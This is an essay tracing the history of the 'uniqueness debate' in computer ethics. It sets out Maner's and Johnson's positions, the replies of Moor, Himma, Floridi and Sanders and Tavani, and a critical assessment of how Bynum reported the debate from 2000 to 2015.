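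Johnson concluded that computer ethics does not require new ethical theories, partly because we could not recognise an issue as ethical unless it connected with moral ideas we already have. If creatures from outer space behaved strangely, we could call their behaviour immoral only if it amounted to something like lying or killing. This argument works against the idea of a problem unconnected to any existing moral idea. It is less effective against someone who thinks the existing idea may be too vague to help, since nearly every problem belongs to the genus "harm" and knowing this does not settle much.

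Moor had already raised a related objection to the 1994 version. He argued that "the novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus", whereas Johnson's metaphor suggests that the genus stays fixed as new species appear within it. His main example was privacy in the United States. Americans first understood it chiefly as protection against the government physically entering their homes. In the 1960s and 1970s the legal concept expanded to cover personal decisions about contraception and abortion. Once computers made it easy to search and combine large stores of personal data, people came to think of privacy largely as control over information. Copyright changed in a similar way when it came to cover programs that only machines can read. In such cases we cannot simply apply the old category, because the new case is changing it.

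Moor was right about this, and Johnson accepts in her 1999 essay that new species sometimes challenge the old categories or straddle several of them. But Moor's history of privacy also counts against any claim that computers are special in having this effect. Computers played no part in the expansion of privacy to cover contraception and abortion, so categories were already changing for other reasons. After Johnson's concession, the two disagreed mainly about how often computing changes our moral categories, and neither tried to measure this.

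### From a unique machine to a separate discipline

Maner argues that computers have unique properties, that these create unique ethical problems, and that these problems give the field a special status. In his abstract for *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, he explains the first step by saying that some issues "inherit" the unique properties of the technology. But a tool with a unique property does not always create a unique moral problem. Suppose a murderer uses a newly discovered poison that works like no other. The poison is essential to the crime, the murderer exploits its unique property, and the crime could not have happened in that form without it. Nobody would call this a new ethical problem, because we already know what to think about poisoning people. Maner could agree, since an older poison provides a satisfactory analogy. His three conditions therefore prove little by themselves,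 and his argument depends almost entirely on the claim that no analogy exists.

In *Computer Ethics: The Evolution of the Uniqueness Revolution* (1997), a paper given at a conference in the Netherlands, Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson distinguished two claims. The evolutionary claim is that computers create new situations in which we must work hard to apply traditional ethics. The revolutionary claim is that the methods and principles of ethics must themselves change. Gotterbarn and Rogerson accepted the evolutionary claim, but pointed out that Maner had inferred the need for new moral principles from the uniqueness of some situations without showing that traditional norms were irrelevant to them. They placed Bynum on the evolutionary side because he wanted computer ethics to advance and protect human values.

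They also thought the revolutionary claim was dangerous. They mainly criticized Krystyna Gorniak-Kocikowska, who predicted in *The Computer Revolution and the Problem of Global Ethics* (1996) that computing would give rise to a new ethical theory. If the old theories no longer apply and the new one does not yet exist, they argued, nobody has good grounds for telling a programmer that an action is wrong. Some programmers might welcome this, but those who wanted to do the right thing would have no way to find out what it was.

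The philosopher Kenneth Himma later identified more exactly what a missing analogy could show. Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, distinguished four claims that people might make in calling computer ethics unique:

- Some acts involving computers have ethical qualities that concepts such as "obligatory" and "permissible" cannot describe.
- Existing theories cannot resolve some of the problems, even in the hands of a perfectly intelligent observer.
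- Some problems resist the analogies that normally help us see how theories apply.
- Computers have moral properties, such as moral standing, that no other non-living artefact has.

Himma treated Maner's argument as a version of the claim about analogies. That claim is about the limits of our knowledge, and existing theories could be adequate to a problem even if we could not see how to apply them. We can also see how to apply a theory without using an analogy. A utilitarian, for example, can estimate the costs and benefits of a policy on encryption without first deciding what encryption resembles. If every analogy failed, we would have reason to look for better ways of applying our principles, but not yet to replace them.

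Floridi and Sanders found a fault in the remaining step, from unique problems to a separate field. Maner had written that for computer ethics to exist as a separate field "there must be a unique domain" for it. This makes a unique domain a necessary condition, so finding one would not prove that the field is separate. Maner could fix this by claiming that a unique domain is sufficient, but Floridi and Sanders thought this less plausible. They denied that a discipline inherits the uniqueness of its topics. Environmental ethics shares concerns such as the value of life with other fields, and may differ from them only in its methods or aims. Conversely, a problem unique to medicine may only require adapting general ethical theory.

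Floridi and Sanders also doubted that Maner had found any uncontroversially unique problem, and did not expect anyone to find one, because moral issues in one area of life are normally connected with those in others. A defender could reply that such problems may yet turn up. The two thought this reply safe but uninteresting, since no evidence could refute it.

They criticized Johnson almost as strongly. They argued that her metaphor leaves the tension between old and new unresolved, because a new species might differ from its ancestors only slightly or so radically that it needs separate treatment. They also objected that she recommended traditional theories without saying which to use when they conflict, and that she ruled out without argument the possibility that computing might teach ethics something in return. This last objection prepared the way for their own theory, which extends moral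 concern to everything that exists, understood as information, but the objection doesn't depend on that theory. Someone can reject Maner's claim that computing forces us to find new principles and still think that it might lead us to better ones.

In *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics* (2002), the philosopher Herman Tavani examined two very different interpretations of the uniqueness claim and found that the arguments established neither. He also rejected two assumptions he saw in both sides' arguments, and concluded that nobody had to accept either side's verdict. He argued that ethical issues about computers are philosophically interesting and deserve attention whether or not they are unique. Maner had come close to granting this when he wrote that the weaker view was a sufficient reason to study them.

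## Bynum's histories and his own verdict, 2000 to today

Bynum told the history of computer ethics several times between 2000 and 2015, and he did not always describe the sides of the dispute in the same way. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, he began three decades before Maner's course, with Norbert Wiener, whom he called the founder of computer ethics. During the Second World War, Wiener helped develop an antiaircraft cannon that could track a fast aeroplane, calculate its path and fire at it. The work led him to cybernetics, the science of systems that use feedback to regulate themselves. He concluded that such systems, combined with digital computers, would bring about a second industrial revolution. Bynum then described a long period of neglect, followed by Donn Parker's work on computer crime and the work of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who was appalled when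 people confided in ELIZA, his program that crudely imitated a psychotherapist. Maner, Moor and Johnson came next.

Bynum ended the article by describing two camps, though he did not yet use the phrase "uniqueness debate". In the "Wiener-Maner-Górniak point of view", computing was ethically revolutionary, and people would have to re-examine the foundations of ethics and even the definition of a human life. The other camp consisted only of Johnson, who, in Bynum's summary, thought the issues were "simply the same old ethics questions with a new twist". Bynum had described Moor's work at some length but put him in neither camp, and he mentioned Gotterbarn only in a list of people working on professional responsibility.

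### Two predictions

The third member of the first camp was Krystyna Gorniak-Kocikowska, whose name Bynum shortens to Górniak. She thought Moor had chosen the wrong precedent when he compared computers with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. In *The Computer Revolution and Global Ethics*, a later version of her 1996 paper, she argued that steam engines replaced manual labour, whereas the printing press and the computer help minds to work faster and exchange ideas. Print let people learn without a tutor or manuscript owner controlling what they read, and they came to see themselves as individuals who could make their own judgements. At first they applied the ethics of the Middle Ages and the Reformation to the resulting problems. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau then revised the idea of human nature, and Kant and Bentham built new ethical theories on it. Gorniak-Kocikowska expected computing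 to go through the same phases in less time. Existing rules would become more and more irrelevant, and people would need a new ethic, "the computer ethic".

This ethic would have to be global, because rules for using computers work only if nearly all users respect them, and because someone acting online can affect distant people from a different culture. Gorniak-Kocikowska did not think Kant or Bentham could supply such rules. Both claimed to speak for everyone, but their idea of a human being was the free and educated European of the Enlightenment.

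Her history gives the prediction only weak support. She acknowledged that print was not the only cause of the changes she described, and that the Chinese had printed books since about 600 without a similar revolution. A new way of spreading ideas evidently does not produce a new ethical theory by itself. The need for worldwide rules does not produce one either, since countries with very different moral traditions deliver each other's mail. In 1996 she wrote that computer ethics "will become universal", but in the later version this sentence reads "should become universal", which is a recommendation. She still predicted a global ethic elsewhere in the paper. Bynum was still quoting the 1996 wording in 2015.

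At the 1999 ETHICOMP meeting in Rome, Johnson offered "a picture of computer ethics in which computer ethics as such disappears". She expected computer ethics to become ordinary ethics, and ordinary ethics to become computer ethics. In 2000 Bynum called her prediction "essentially the opposite" of the other one, because she expected the theories of Bentham and Kant to survive. He also wrote that if these theories remained unaffected, computer ethics would "consequently" disappear as a distinct branch. That doesn't follow, since medical ethics uses the same theories and has not disappeared.

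Bynum gave Johnson a better argument in his 2001 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument was that once computers become so ordinary that we no longer notice them, we will not need a special name for the ethical questions they raise. He now called her prediction "not inconsistent" with Gorniak-Kocikowska's, since Johnson's was about the name of the field and Gorniak-Kocikowska's was about the content of ethics. Both could come true if a new global ethic arose and people called it ethics. Bynum may not have been fully satisfied with this reconciliation. In the abstract of his September 2001 journal article, *Computer ethics: Its birth and its future*, he still described the predictions as "alternative visions" of the field's future.

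### From camps to a named debate

Bynum left the two camps out of the 2001 encyclopedia entry and compared definitions of the field instead. He described those of Maner, Johnson, Moor and Gotterbarn, and added one that he had used himself and traced to Wiener. Under that definition, computer ethics studies how computing affects human values such as health, freedom and privacy. He called Moor's "the best available definition" because it was compatible with many ethical theories and reflected an understanding of how technological revolutions proceed. The disagreement between Maner and Johnson appeared only as a difference between their definitions.

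Bynum first referred to the debate by name in his 2008 handbook chapter, where he also gave Moor, Gotterbarn and the philosopher Luciano Floridi their own sections. In a version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry from before 2015, he gave the "uniqueness debate" its own heading and presented Gorniak-Kocikowska's prediction as a contribution that reinforced Maner's claim. By 2015 he had removed Johnson's prediction from the entry but kept Gorniak-Kocikowska's in a section on globalization.

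This arrangement makes it hard to separate whether computers create new problems from whether ethics needs new theory. In the 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bynum wrote that Johnson denied there were "wholly new ethics problems requiring additions to traditional ethical theories". This wording joins the two questions, but someone could propose a new theory for an old problem, such as cruelty to animals. If we treat the questions as one, any new theory from computer ethics will look like evidence for Maner's view.

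The camps of 2000 do not fit Maner and Johnson very well either. Maner thought the weaker view was enough to justify the field. Johnson accepted that new cases could strain old categories, so it was unfair to say that she saw only the same old questions. Bynum was more careful in 2015, when he reported that Johnson agreed with Maner that computing had generated specific new questions, such as whether the law should protect the ownership of software.

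### Was Wiener a radical?

The 2015 entry also contains Bynum's fullest encyclopedia account of Wiener. Wiener thought that human beings are patterns of information that persist while matter flows through them, like whirlpools in a river. He held that our bodies equip us to learn and choose, and that the purpose of a human life is to flourish by doing so. He therefore adopted what he called "great principles of justice". People should be free to develop their abilities, what is just between two people should remain just if they change places, and goodwill should extend to all humanity. He added that the state should not restrict freedom more than necessary.

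Wiener never explained how he analysed particular cases, so Bynum reconstructed the method from his books. Wiener cleared up any vague terms and then tried to apply his society's existing laws, rules and practices, provided they were ethically acceptable. If these were not enough, he turned to his principles of justice, but he still looked for a solution that fitted the society's traditions as well as possible. Bynum added that the method does not require training in philosophy, since any adult who gets by in a reasonably just society knows most of the relevant rules.

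Someone who works this way does not believe computing has made existing ethics obsolete. The method is close to the traditionalist account that Johnson criticised, and she might have found it too conservative. Wiener did, however, check whether the old rules were acceptable before extending them. His principles of freedom, equality and benevolence were not new either, since they are close to the liberty, equality and fraternity of the French Revolution. In *Flourishing Ethics* (2006), Bynum quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener called the new machines "secondary in all matters of value" to the proper evaluation of human beings for their own sake.

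There is still a case for putting Wiener among the radicals. He expected automation to transform every part of society, and his picture of a person as a pattern of information differed sharply from the usual ones. Bynum's two camps don't account for someone who was radical about society and human nature but fairly conservative about how to settle a moral question.

It is also doubtful that Wiener founded the field. By Bynum's own account, Wiener did not think he was creating a branch of ethics, and computer ethicists did not examine his ideas extensively until 1999. "Forerunner" would describe Wiener better. The label "Wiener-Maner-Górniak" suggests a tradition, but Maner reached his position without Wiener's help. Still, van den Hoven and Weckert, in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, credit Bynum with first bringing Wiener's importance to the attention of people interested in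 the ethics of information technology, and this may be Bynum's most valuable work as a historian.

### Flourishing Ethics

In the 2015 entry, Bynum reported Maner's claim about wholly new problems without endorsing it. He was more favorable to the prediction of a global ethic, writing that "Górniak may well be right" because the internet lets people from every culture debate ethics together for the first time. He also asked whose laws should govern speech online and whether the gap between rich and poor countries would widen. These problems cross borders, but that does not show that people need a new ethic to deal with them.

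Bynum also wrote that two theories "appear to be confirming" the prediction. One was Floridi's information ethics, which extends moral concern to everything that exists. The other was Bynum's own Flourishing Ethics, which he had presented in 2006 as a theory beginning to come together from the work of several computer ethicists.

Flourishing Ethics begins with Aristotle, who held that a being flourishes by doing excellently what it is especially equipped to do. For humans this means reasoning well and acting on the results, which they can do only in a community. Bynum saw Wiener's and Moor's ethical theories as versions of the same idea, because both valued autonomy and justice and put human flourishing at the centre.

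Bynum then extended the theory beyond human beings. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and Wiener considered it the greatest natural evil because everything we value eventually decays. Plants, animals, societies and some machines create order around themselves while increasing entropy in the universe as a whole. Bynum concluded that their flourishing is good and that ethics should take it into account.

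Entropy can't support this conclusion by itself, because an efficient tyranny also creates order. Bynum excluded such cases by speaking of "just societies" and "well-behaved" machines. But he could not derive justice or good behaviour from physics, so the theory still depends on older moral ideas.

According to Bynum, Flourishing Ethics resolves three "anomalies" in the traditional theories. Followers of one theory often reject all the others. Each theory handles some cases badly, as when Kant forbids a lie that would prevent a catastrophe. The old theories also do not easily cover robots, cyborgs and other new kinds of agent. Only this last anomaly has much to do with computing, and Bynum attributed it partly to genetic engineering. He also found a very early version of the human-centred theory in Aristotle, and he acknowledged that environmental ethicists had argued for decades for something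 like the wider one. None of this suggests that computers forced philosophers to discover new principles.

Bynum compared the change of perspective to that of Copernicus, whose astronomy eventually replaced Ptolemy's. But he wrote in his abstract that the new theory would probably deepen and broaden our understanding of the great ethical theories without replacing them. In 2015 he similarly described Floridi's theory as a supplement to traditional theories, and said that traditional considerations could sometimes override it.

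Neither theory therefore confirms the prediction as Bynum first reported it. In 2000 he wrote that local theories, including those of Bentham and Kant, would "eventually be superseded". In 2015 he wrote only that such theories were unlikely to apply worldwide and that computer ethics had "the potential to provide a global ethic". This weaker prediction is easier to defend, since computer ethics had produced new theories meant to apply worldwide. However, Gorniak-Kocikowska meant rules that nearly all computer users would respect, and two proposals by philosophers are not evidence of that. Bynum was also citing his own work as confirmation, since one of the two proposals was his.

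The two theories give different accounts of evil. Bynum's depends on entropy as physicists understand it, while Floridi, in a passage that Bynum quotes, insisted that he meant something else by the word. Floridi is also hard to cite in support of Maner's position, since he and Sanders had rejected Maner's argument.

Kantar and Bynum (2021) returned to the subject in *Global ethics for the digital age*, adding Bynum's longtime collaborator Simon Rogerson as a fourth example beside Aristotle, Wiener and Moor. They wrote that Flourishing Ethics "is not a single ethical theory" but a family of similar theories that people could apply in many cultures. Because it leaves room for local differences, this view is even further from the idea of one ethic replacing the rest.

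Bynum's practical work also resembles Johnson's more than Maner's. In *Anonymity on the Internet and Ethical Accountability*, a summary of a talk from autumn 1997, he considered how to protect people's privacy online while still holding wrongdoers to account. He recommended looking for similar circumstances outside cyberspace, a method he found "often very productive". Patients, for example, give up some privacy to their doctors, who promise to keep what they learn confidential except in extraordinary circumstances. Internet users could likewise deal through a trusted third party who knows their identity. Bynum was approaching a new problem by extending an old arrangement, though this does not refute Maner, who never claimed that every computing problem lacked an analogy.

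His position was therefore closer to Moor's than to that of the camp he had named after Wiener, Maner and Gorniak-Kocikowska. He expected computing to change ethics considerably, mostly by adding to what was already there. In *The history of digital ethics* (2022), the philosopher Vincent Müller quotes a similar prediction by Moor, that future ethical theory would be "recognizable but reconfigured". Moor thought computer ethics would neither produce a wholly separate theory nor disappear into ordinary ethics.

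### A participant's history

Bynum had close ties to the people whose claims he presented as revolutionary. He had published Maner's *Starter Kit* and organised a conference with him. Gorniak-Kocikowska taught at Bynum's university, presented her prediction at a conference he helped to organise, and published it in a collection he edited with Rogerson. That collection also contained Maner's 1996 paper. These ties don't show that he was biased. He also published Moor, whom he praised more highly than anyone except Wiener, and he always credited Johnson with the textbook that set the field's agenda. In *Flourishing Ethics* he thanked all four for their comments.

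His omissions are a more serious problem. In the 2015 entry he quoted Maner's argument about missing analogies at length and wrote that the debate it provoked had led to "a number of useful contributions". He listed papers by Tavani, Himma, and Floridi and Sanders, who had all found fault with the case for uniqueness, but did not explain their arguments. He did not list Gotterbarn and Rogerson's 1997 paper, though he ran ETHICOMP with Rogerson and probably knew of it. Readers of the entry learn that Maner made a bold claim, that Johnson disagreed, and that later developments appear to support a prediction on Maner's side, but not that several philosophers had examined Maner's argument and found it inadequate.

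Many people meet the debate through Bynum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still carried his entry in its Winter 2018 edition, and Müller relied on him for Johnson's prediction. But Müller disagreed with Bynum about who first used the term "computer ethics". He thought it was probably Johnson, in an article for engineers, and noted that others credit Maner. The disagreement may depend on which version of Maner's *Starter Kit* one counts, since Müller cited the Helvetia Press edition, which appeared two years after Maner began handing it out. It may also depend on whether the term has to appear in print, since Bynum dates Maner's choice of it to 1976.

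Müller agreed with Maner that some of the field's issues are new. He named search engines, automated weapons and existential risk from artificial intelligence, among others, but did not ask whether older cases could guide us in dealing with them.
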